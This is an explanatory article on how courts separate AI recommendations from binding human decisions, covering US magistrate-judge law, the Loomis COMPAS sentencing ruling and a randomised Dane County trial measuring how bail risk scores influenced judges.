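# AI Recommendation and Human Decision in Courts and Legal Practice

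## What separates a recommendation from a decision in law

Courts and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, find precedents, summarise files, estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, propose outcomes and draft rulings. In a few places, software also issues binding orders. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, a legal article, cites a count of 125 AI and "cyberjustice" tools in use or being tested across European jurisdictions. The count comes from the AI advisory board of CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice.

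Most of the rules that governments, courts and professional bodies have written for this software rest on the principle that AI may assist but a human must decide. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025), in *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, traces this principle through European policy documents from 2018 onwards. The Council of the European Union, for instance, concluded in 2020 that a human being must always make a court's decision and that no court may delegate it to an AI tool.

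The principle is hard to apply because it depends on knowing where assisting stops and deciding starts. Legislators and judges have put that boundary in different places, and they disagree about what the human must do after the software has finished. These choices affect whether the person who loses can hold someone responsible for the decision (accountability) and whether the people it binds have reason to accept it (legitimacy).

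### The terms

A determination is an act by someone with legal authority that settles a person's legal position and binds until someone with the power to do so sets it aside. Judgments for debts and refusals of bail are both determinations. A recommendation proposes an answer but leaves the power to settle the question with someone else. The difference is one of authority rather than quality, so a retired judge's letter on who should win an appeal can't be enforced, even if it is better reasoned than the judgment that follows. A recommendation can become a determination without any change to its text once a judge signs it.

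A decision aid is software that gives its output, typically a risk score or a suggested outcome, to the person who decides. A judge can override the recommendation by departing from it, or rubber-stamp it by approving it without considering the merits.

Assisting a judge means supplying material for the judgment, such as a transcript, a list of cases or a calculation. Judging means weighing that material and deciding who is right. Software's legal power does not depend on how sophisticated it is. Automating a task changes who or what does the work, but does not by itself change who holds binding authority, the legal power to make a determination that the state will enforce. A court can leave the calculation of interest entirely to software and keep all of its authority. A legislature could also give binding force to a simple ten-line program that orders payment whenever a deadline passes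 with no defence on file, and the order would be as enforceable against the debtor as a judgment after trial.

Strikaitė-Latušinskaja sorts court AI into supportive and substitutive models by who holds the final authority. This is a sound starting point, but it classifies a system by its formal place in the procedure and does not account for how much thinking the judge does after reading the output.

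A legal determination needs legal authority, the decider's own consideration of the merits, and answerability, meaning the decider's duty to give reasons and to face appeal, discipline or other consequences. In an ordinary trial one judge supplies all three, so it is easy to miss that they are separate. A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread has authority and will answer for the result on appeal, but only the clerk has considered the merits, and the clerk has no authority and no public duty to explain. A tribunal that listens carefully but gives no reasons and permits no appeal has authority and has considered the merits, but it is not answerable. A rule that "a human must decide" could refer to any of these requirements, and a drafter who ensures that a human holds the authority can easily assume that the other two will follow.

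### One unpaid invoice, five steps

Suppose a printing firm sues a café for $2,400, the price of a batch of menus. The café's owner files a defence saying that a third of the menus carried last year's prices, and that the printer agreed to take $800 off when she phoned him the next day. The printer denies that the call took place. A court could give software a gradually larger role in this case.

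At the first step, the program only sorts the file. It labels the claim as a contract debt, checks the fee and the deadlines, and sends the papers to a queue. If the court stops the software there, a person still does everything a layperson would recognise as judging, from reading the papers and hearing both sides to deciding about the phone call and writing the ruling. But the worst error in the case could still come from sorting, which most people would call clerical. If the owner sent her defence as a plain email, for example, the program might file it as general correspondence and send the claim to the undefended queue, where the printer would win without anyone weighing the case.

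If the program also summarises the file, the judge still chooses the outcome, but from material that the program selected. A summary such as "the defendant disputes the quality of the goods" is accurate but omits the phone call, on which $800 depends. The judge can always open the full file but may not do so with sixty claims listed that day, so part of the judge's remaining work is deciding when to distrust a summary that looks complete.

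Next the program suggests a judgment of $1,600 for the printer. The human can still accept or override it, but she now has to consider the merits with an answer already in front of her. An obvious worry here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have changed the answer.

At the fourth step, the program drafts the ruling, with the facts, the law and the reasons in order, and leaves the judge to read, correct and sign it. The reasons are then weaker evidence that the judge thought the case through, because the draft includes them whether or not anyone has. A judge who writes her own reasons has to deal with the phone call, and she may find halfway through that her reasons do not support her result.

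Finally, the program issues the order. The café owes $1,600 and the printer can enforce the order, although no human has acted. A person gets involved only if the café objects or appeals, and that person may be the first to consider the merits. Whether this is good enough depends on how long the owner has to object, whether her objection cancels the order or only lets her argue against it at a disadvantage, and whether she understands from the letter that she has to act.

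Binding authority is exercised only at the last of these steps, so a rule that relies on a human signature separates recommendation from decision between the draft and the order. But the judge may begin to give the case less consideration of her own much earlier, as soon as she relies on the summary. Lawyers use "meaningful human involvement" to mean a human part substantial enough that the law does not treat the decision as automated. The signature on the order does not show whether the café's case received it.

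### How US law drew the line between two kinds of judge

Legislators had to divide power between overloaded officials and their helpers long before software became a concern. The division is unusually explicit in the federal trial courts of the United States. District judges in these courts hold office for life, and Congress may not cut their salaries. Article III of the Constitution gives them these protections so that they can rule without fear of reprisal. The district judges appoint magistrate judges to eight-year terms to help with their work. Because magistrate judges lack the Article III protections, the Constitution limits what they may settle. Congress set out the division of power between the two in section 636 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code.

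Section 636(b)(1) has two tracks. On the first, a district judge may designate a magistrate judge to "hear and determine" a pretrial matter. The resulting order is binding, and the district judge may reconsider it only on a showing that it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Congress excepted eight kinds of motion from this track, most of which can end a case or severely weaken one side, including motions for an injunction, for summary judgment, to dismiss, and to suppress evidence in a criminal case. On the second track, which covers these motions, the magistrate judge may still hold the hearing and take testimony but can only submit proposed findings and a recommendation. The magistrate judge may therefore do much the same work on either track, and whether it results in a determination or a recommendation depends on the type of motion.

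Under the U.S. Code, both sides receive the recommendation and have fourteen days to object. The district judge must then make a "de novo" (fresh) determination of any part to which a party objects, and may accept, reject or modify that part, take more evidence, or send the matter back with instructions. A party who doesn't object has no right to this fresh determination under the provision, which works better for people with lawyers than for people without them.

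In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, how much work a fresh determination takes. Prosecutors had charged Raddatz with unlawfully receiving a firearm. He asked the court to suppress statements he had made to federal agents, saying they had promised to have the charge dismissed if he cooperated. The agents denied this. A magistrate heard the witnesses, found an agent's testimony "more credible" and recommended denying the motion. The district judge read the transcript and the recommendation, heard argument from the lawyers and adopted the recommendation without calling any witnesses. Raddatz was convicted, largely on the transcript of the same hearing, and sentenced to six months in prison and a long probation. An appeals court held that the judge could not constitutionally decide whom to believe without hearing the witnesses himself.

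Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, disagreed. Congress had called for a de novo determination, and a Senate committee had rejected an earlier draft that would have had the judge "hear de novo" the contested parts. The House committee had explained that the judge would normally work from the magistrate's record. On due process, Burger set out a three-part test: the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the public. He thought that a suppression hearing matters less than a trial, and that the judge's freedom to recall witnesses if in doubt was protection enough. He also found Article III satisfied so long as the judge made the final decision, and said the judge could give the magistrate's proposals whatever weight they deserved.

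Justice Stewart's dissent depended on the meaning of "de novo," which lawyers had long used for a decision that gives no special weight to the earlier one. The judge had only two irreconcilable stories, neither implausible on paper. Stewart argued that without seeing the witnesses, the judge could reach the magistrate's conclusion only by deferring to it. He did not think every case required a second hearing. A dispute over whether an affidavit justified a search warrant, for instance, needs no witnesses. Justice Marshall, in a separate dissent, wrote that the judge could only accept the magistrate's findings blindly or flip a coin, and that in a case like this the magistrate's report "is no mere 'recommendation.'"

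The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court conceded a point in a footnote that helps the dissenters. Burger assumed that a district judge was unlikely to reject a magistrate's view of a witness's honesty without hearing the witness, and added that doing so could raise "serious questions." Marshall had a strong reply. If the judge cannot responsibly reject the magistrate's view on the papers alone, then accepting it on the papers alone is deference. Appeals courts later built a rule on this asymmetry, under which a judge can accept a magistrate's credibility findings after reading the record but may have to hear witnesses before rejecting them. Bea, a federal appeals judge, described it as well established in his circuit and most others that a district judge must hold a new hearing before departing from credibility findings favourable to a defendant.

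Burger was probably closer to what Congress wanted, although the dissenters probably described more accurately what the district judge did. In the café dispute, whether the phone call took place depends on one person's word against another's, as in Raddatz, and a judge who reviews a suggested outcome on the papers has no more evidence than the program had. Marshall wrote that a judge would almost never be open to challenge after giving reasons that showed an independent view of the facts and explaining why that view did not require hearing the witnesses. Justice Powell, who dissented in part, endorsed this approach. Under it, a reviewing court relies on the reasons to conclude that the judge considered the case, so it matters a great deal who or what writes them.

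The U.S. Code also allows a magistrate judge to decide a civil case rather than recommend a decision. Under section 636(c), if the parties consent, a magistrate judge may conduct all proceedings, including the trial, and order the entry of judgment. The losing party then appeals directly to the court of appeals, as with any other district court judgment. The clerk tells the parties about the option, any judge who raises it again must tell them they may refuse without penalty, and the district court can take the case back for good cause. The magistrate judge's training and working habits are the same in both roles, but the parties' consent, under a scheme Congress authorised, allows the magistrate judge to issue a judgment instead of a recommendation. Arbitration providers now rely on a related idea when they invite parties to consent to using a machine.

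### "The one who decides must hear"

Raddatz's lawyers drew their main argument from a dispute over livestock agents' fees. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture cut the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents brought fifty suits, claiming they had been denied the "full hearing" the law required. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. The agents alleged that the Secretary himself had neither heard nor read any of it, had not looked at their briefs, and knew about the case only from conversations with his staff.

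In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order could not stand if the official responsible for it had not considered the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes noted that the official who had heard the argument took no responsibility for the order, while the official who took responsibility had not heard the argument. "The one who decides must hear," Hughes wrote, using "hear" in a broad sense. Examiners may take evidence, competent subordinates may sift and analyse it, and parties may argue in writing. But the officer who decides must consider and appraise the evidence that justifies the decision.

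Most of what courts now ask of software would count as sifting and analysing. Hughes's reasoning in the opinion is more awkward. He wrote that courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive on the assumption that the official has considered the evidence and conscientiously reached his conclusions from it. If a program produced the findings and the official merely adopted them, that assumption is false, and the case for deferring to the findings on review fails.

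The dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, which declared the order void in 1938 because the Secretary had not allowed the full hearing. According to a summary by CaseMine, a legal database, the Secretary had signed 180 findings with only a few changes to the rates. Staff of the Bureau of Animal Industry had prepared the findings, and the bureau's representatives had also prosecuted the case. The agents first saw the findings when they received the final order. This is about as close as the pre-computer cases come to a judge signing a machine's draft, with the added defect that one of the parties wrote the draft.

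By 1941 a new order was before the U.S. Supreme Court. The agents' lawyers had put the Secretary on the witness stand, as the 1936 ruling seemed to invite, and questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Court that this should never have happened. He reasoned that such questioning of a judge "would be destructive of judicial responsibility" and that an official doing similar work deserved the same protection. He remarked in passing that the Secretary had dealt with the enormous record much as judges do.

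Together, the *Morgan* rulings create a duty and bar the most direct way of proving a breach. There are good reasons for the bar. Without it, every disappointed litigant would want to cross-examine the judge, and judges would start deciding cases with cross-examination in mind. But it leaves the losing side with only outward signs, such as who held the hearing, what the parties saw and when, and whether the reasons address the arguments. Software may add a new kind of sign, since a court's system could log that a judge opened a draft at 10:02 and signed it at 10:03. The *Morgan* rulings, which concerned cattle fees, do not settle whether a party could rely on such a log or whether asking for it counts as probing the judge's mind.

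### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The majority's argument in *Raddatz* depended on who the magistrate was, so it does not establish that a judge may adopt a program's recommendation on the same terms. Justice Blackmun, who supplied the fifth vote in the U.S. Supreme Court, defended the procedure by describing the district judge as a "backup" jurist. Raddatz had already had one neutral decision-maker who saw and heard the witnesses, and the judge's review gave him a second chance. Blackmun saw no reason to think that recommending is more prone to error than finally deciding. He also listed the safeguards behind the recommendation: rules on competence and impartiality, appointment by the district judges, and possible removal by them. Marshall's dissent lists incompetence, misconduct and neglect of duty among the grounds for removal.

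Most of this is lost if a program replaces the magistrate judge. Nobody has heard the witnesses, and the judge, no longer a backup, is the only person at the court who may have thought about the case. A magistrate judge who neglects the work can lose the post, while a court that stops using a program is only making a purchasing decision. The magistrate judge also has to file the recommendation and send it to both parties, who can object to any part of it before it takes effect. A court could do the same with a program's output, and this would be one of the easier ways to narrow the gap between the program and a magistrate judge, but adopting a decision aid does not make it happen automatically.

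Like an AI system, the human assistants Hughes had in mind in 1936 had no power to decide, so they may seem a closer comparison. But they were public employees, and a superior could ask them why they had left something out and expect a truthful answer.

### Why accountability and legitimacy seem to need the line

The argument from accountability is that only people can answer for a decision. A judge gives reasons, an appeal court tests them, and a judge who persistently fails at the job can face discipline. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* adds that a fully automated court would shift discretion towards the engineers who built the system, and a litigant cannot appeal against an engineer. An appeal might still correct the café's bill, but nobody would answer for the error. Leaving the decision to a human is supposed to prevent this by making a named person responsible.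 One may object that a judge who merely adopts a recommendation then answers for reasoning she never did. A defender could reply that the prospect of blame gives her a motive to check. That is a fair reply, but the motive is weak if she has no time to check, or if nobody is likely to find out that she did not, and the 1941 ruling makes finding out difficult.

The argument from legitimacy concerns the people whom a decision binds. Its best-known form comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's essay *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). Fuller distinguished ways of settling matters by how the affected person takes part. People vote in an election, negotiate a contract, and in adjudication present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. In his view, anything that makes that participation meaningless damages adjudication itself, however sensible the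 outcome. The proofs and arguments must therefore reach someone whom they could persuade and who has the power to act on them. Marshall made a similar point in the U.S. Supreme Court when he gave two separate grounds for the rule that whoever decides a case must hear it. One was the risk of error, and the other was that a person facing a grievous loss is entitled, as a matter of basic fairness, to tell his story to the official who will judge it. The Court's 1938 opinion in *Morgan v. United States* likewise tied a fair and open hearing to public confidence as well as to legal validity.

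Blackmun gave participation less weight than others on that bench did. He thought the Due Process Clause was chiefly about accurate results, and this is probably the disagreement that matters most when machines are involved. Anyone who fully accepts Blackmun's view should be willing to let a program decide the menu case if programs get more such cases right than judges do. On Fuller's view, the café's owner could get the right bill and still have a complaint, because she had not told the story of the phone call to anyone capable of believing it.

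## Risk scores for judges: the Loomis ruling and the Dane County trial

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something that a court wants to prevent, such as committing another crime or missing a hearing. American judges mostly see these scores at sentencing and shortly after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant before trial. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on scores at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine the sentence. Researchers later ran a randomised trial of a different score at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The results give some idea of whether judges can follow a rule like this, and whether anyone else could tell if they did.

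### A high score and a prison sentence

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in," which in Wisconsin allows the judge to consider them when sentencing for the admitted offences.

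The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses the criminal file and an interview with the defendant to produce three risk scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in choosing the sentence.

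At the hearing, the judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools all suggested that he was very likely to reoffend. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

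Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison, and that a judge looking at its bar chart does not know which population the program has compared the defendant with, or even whether that population comes from Wisconsin. The judge denied the request, saying that he had used the score to corroborate his other findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

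### What Loomis could check

Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the score had violated his right to due process (a fair procedure) in three ways. First, defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not find out how the program weighed the facts about him because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the majority, answered that he had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including one showing that police had arrested him twelve times. He could have corrected any wrong answers, she wrote, and pointed to other evidence that the score was too high.

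This protects against clerical mistakes, but only in the information entered into the program. If the program gave old arrests too much weight, neither Loomis nor the judge had any way to find out.

Loomis next argued that the score described a group rather than him. Northpointe's own guide says that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections gives the example of a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision. He will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. For reasons like this, the department expects its staff to disagree with the program in about 10% of cases. Bradley agreed that a sentence could be challenged if the score had determined it, but thought that a score considered along with other factors gave the judge more complete information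 about the individual.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The two sides could not agree on how it did so because its method was a trade secret. The majority accepted the practice because men and women reoffend at different rates, and a program that ignored this would misclassify both. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

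Research on the accuracy of COMPAS was mixed in 2016. A New York study had found its general reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A later Californian study concluded that it was reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The news organisation ProPublica had just analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and reported that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding. Nobody had yet completed a study of how well COMPAS worked on people in Wisconsin.

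### The limits and the warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent but set limits on the use of risk scores in future cases. A judge may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Within these limits, a judge may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set the conditions of supervision.

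Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and carry five written cautions:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
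- The comparison group is a national sample, no one has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and users must keep checking and readjusting such tools as populations change.
- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions rather than for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply. Deciding whether Loomis could live safely in the community was, in practice, the same as deciding whether he should go to prison, because a judge who rules out probation has few alternatives to prison. Yet a judge may consider the score in the first decision, as long as it isn't determinative, but may not use it to determine the second. A judge could easily follow both instructions in good faith and still reason exactly as Loomis's judge did at the original hearing.

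### "Consider" and "rely"

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the outcome but was concerned that the majority had sometimes used "rely" and "consider" as if they were interchangeable. The appeals court had asked whether judges may *rely* on COMPAS. Citing a dictionary, she explained that to rely on something is to depend on it or place full confidence in it, while to consider it is to observe or weigh it. She read the ruling as allowing judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it for the sentence, which would violate due process.

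The distinction between weighing a score and relying on it is clear at the extremes. A judge who imprisons everyone with a score above seven relies on the program, and a judge who glances at the score and sets it aside does not. The distinction is less clear in between, because weighing a score means letting it tip the balance when the other factors are close. The sentence then depends on the score, which is one meaning of "rely". And if a score could never change a sentence, there would be little reason to show it to a judge. Perhaps the best reading is that a score may tip the balance but may not determine the sentence by itself. That rule is sensible, but much weaker than a ban on reliance sounds. European judges have since faced a similar problem in asking whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score.

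### Can an appeal court tell the difference?

Even with a clear rule, an appeal court has to determine whether the judge followed it. At sentencing, the judge in Loomis's case named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. When Loomis later challenged the sentence, the judge said the tools had made no difference. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the later statement and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight."

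The law made this result likely. Wisconsin's appeal courts strongly presume that a sentence is reasonable, and a defendant who says the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS.

The judge may well have been telling the truth when he said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but it is at least as important to know what he would have done with a low one. A judge might send someone with Loomis's record to prison if he had no score or a high one, but hesitate if the score were two out of ten. He could then truthfully say that the sentence would have been the same without the score, even though a low score could have changed it. The majority didn't ask about a low score, and it is hard to see how the judge could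 have given a reliable answer.

There is also some reason to doubt that judges know what influences their decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes several studies in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to use few. In a 1975 study, judges setting bail said that they considered the charges, the defendant's record, employment and local ties, but they appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a later bail experiment, a two-factor rule best explained the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If this is typical, a judge's sincere statement that the score was one factor among many is weak evidence that it was. If Justice Frankfurter was right in 1941 that courts should not question a judge about how he reached a decision, nobody could have questioned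 Loomis's judge about this either.

Soon after the ruling, the law professor Christopher Slobogin made a practical objection: other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever the court said about determinative factors. His objection appears in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica story republished by Urban Milwaukee. He was probably right about the incentive, since few judges would want to explain why they released someone whom the program had marked as dangerous and who then committed a violent crime.

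Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to evaluate on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual defendant. She pointed out that the justices had repeatedly asked at oral argument how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, but her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

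Her proposal resembles that of Justice Marshall, who wanted the judge's written reasons in *Raddatz* to serve as evidence of independent thought. It would let an appeal court check that the judge understood what the score was worth, and it would give the defendant something specific to dispute. It would not reveal whether the judge would have decided differently without the score, because nobody can repeat the same sentencing hearing. But researchers can hide the score at random in many cases and compare the results.

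### How the Dane County trial worked

When someone is arrested in Dane County, a judge decides whether to release them before trial on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or to require them to deposit cash bail first. The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to produce three scores. Two rate, from one to six, the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources, into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

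In the Dane County trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff in the clerk's office calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the information behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. A court employee assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so the choice of which cases got a printout was practically random. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and often heard more from the lawyers. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation, unlike judges in some Chinese courts, where departing from a suggestion can set off a warning.

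The trial assigned cases for about thirty months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses cover the first twelve months of cases, with a year of follow-up for each. The researchers kept only the first hearing for each person, which left 1,891 cases. The judge saw the score in 948 of these and did not see it in the other 943. The researchers recorded the bail decision and whether the person later missed court, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime.

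Judges gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group. Imai and colleagues concluded that showing judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

### Why agreement is not influence

A total can stay the same while individual decisions change. Checking for this requires comparing each decision with the recommendation in that case. The comparison can include cases where the judge never saw the recommendation, because staff calculated the PSA for everyone. The counts below come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

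| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge agreed | 510 | 543 |
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge agreed | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The right-hand column shows that judges who saw the program's recommendation matched it three times out of four, but judges who had not seen it matched it 70% of the time. The right-hand column alone therefore can't show that the program was making most of the decisions. Both the judge and the program look at a person's criminal record, and both favour signature bonds in most cases. In the group with the hidden score, about 57% of decisions would have matched the recommendations by chance alone.

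Influence is the share of decisions that match the recommendation when the judge sees it, minus the share that match when it is hidden. In Dane County it was 75.5% minus 69.9%, or 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the true figure plausibly lies between about 2 and 10. A court that monitors only agreement learns very little about influence. Two judges might both match the program in 90% of cases when they see its recommendation, but if one would also match it in 90% without seeing it and the other in only 60%, the program has had no net influence on the first judge and has changed many of the second judge's decisions.

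The table also shows why the number of signature bonds stayed at 705. When the PSA recommended cash bail, judges set it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, they gave one in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 89% after seeing it. Showing judges the score thus made them harsher with some people, who had to find bail money as a result, and more lenient with about as many others.

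These figures bear on the statement that helped uphold Loomis's sentence, which was that the sentence would have been the same without the score. If the Dane County judges had said the same of their decisions after every hearing, they would have been right most of the time. They would have been wrong in about one case in eighteen, and probably more, because 5.6 percentage points is a net figure and some judges may have moved away from the recommendation. An appeal court could not have identified those cases. A defendant can't use the figure to show whether the score changed the decision in his own case, because it describes a whole set of decisions.

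It also doesn't show whether the judge had a good reason to change her decision. If the printout reminds her of two missed court dates and she changes her mind, that counts as influence, but most people would welcome it. Staff gave judges the criminal history together with the recommendation, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the facts. Judges may also have learned how the PSA works from the cases where they saw it and applied this to the others, which would make the measured influence too small. The researchers assume that this did not happen, and restricted their data to first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

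### Did the score improve the decisions?

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the same paper, looked at two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can count the false negatives, but they can't observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

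Random assignment gets around this problem. Since only chance divided the two groups, each should have the same share of arrested people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Those who got a signature bond are recorded as successes, and those who got cash bail are the judge's false positives. If recorded successes go up by one percentage point when judges see the score, false positives must have gone down by one point.

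In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the score was hidden, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when it was shown. This implies 0.7 percentage points fewer false positives. False negatives were also lower with the score shown, at 21.3% rather than 22.4%. Both differences are improvements, but they are small enough to be chance. Using slightly updated data and a more careful method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either type of error for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes.

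They also estimated that simply following the PSA would have led to worse decisions than the judges made. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in 25%, and much of the additional bail would have fallen on people who did not need it. The judges' overrides therefore improved decisions overall, but showing judges the PSA did not make them noticeably better at knowing when to override it.

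Seeing the score may have affected judges' decisions about men and women differently. Judges set cash bail for 21% of women when they did not see the score and 16% when they did. For men, the figures were 26% and 28%. Imai and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, and it may not hold in the full data.

The trial was limited to one county and one simple tool. The 2024 version of the paper refers to "the same human judge" deciding in both groups, so the results may depend on the habits of very few people. The researchers describe their analysis of the interim data as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. They also define an error only by what someone would have done on a signature bond, although a judge setting bail may have other legitimate concerns.

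### Which judges override well

The usual argument for keeping a judge in charge is that she can override the program when it is wrong, but this helps only if she overrides it in the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied whether 62 bail judges did so. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study relied on the random assignment of cases to judges and used machine learning models trained to predict the judges' decisions. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

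To find out why, Angelova and her co-authors collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details helped a model predict the better judges' decisions but made it worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which isn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct before trial. This suggests that the better judges use extra information selectively, although 62 judges is a small sample for conclusions about types of judge.

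In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool at sentencing that was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used it and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, found that they often overrode it. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency, and race predicted departures towards longer sentences for black defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to divert people from prison. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may not be true if judges had seen something worrying that the tool missed. On that assumption, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly, which is roughly what the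 legislature had wanted. By departing from the tool, judges frustrated part of its purpose and may have added a racial bias of their own. A judge who overrides a recommendation has not rubber-stamped it but may still have considered the case poorly.

### Has anyone shown over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for automation bias, a common concern among critics of court software, in research on bail, sentencing and parole. They concluded that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance." The tools have had modest effects at most on real decisions, and judges often override them. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time.

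Laboratory studies with ordinary participants are broadly consistent with this. In one, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat larger effects, with the odds of incarceration about 37% lower where courts used risk tools. But the analysis rated more than half of the studies as being at serious risk of bias and the overall evidence as weak.

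Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that the Dane County judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. According to the trial's own table, decisions matched the PSA in 75.5% of cases where the score was shown and 70% of cases where it was hidden. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, but it leaves out the difference between the two groups, which is the only part of the agreement that the score could have caused.

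It is unclear how far the conclusion extends. The studies come overwhelmingly from the United States. Most of the tools are old-fashioned statistical formulas that add up points for age and prior convictions, and the authors found only one real-world use of a more advanced method, by Pennsylvania's parole board. Their search was not exhaustive, and they say they cannot tell whether better technology would change the result. They also mention research suggesting that workload and individual thinking styles affect how people respond to automated advice. A judge with sixty claims listed for the day may behave quite differently from a judge in a trial.

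A small influence does not rule out automation bias either. Detecting the bias requires cases in which the output is known to be wrong, and bail decisions rarely provide these because nobody knows in advance who will miss court. A direct test would give judges invented case files, some with deliberately mistaken recommendations, and count how many mistakes they caught. It could also vary the time allowed, to come closer to the conditions in busy courts that worry people.

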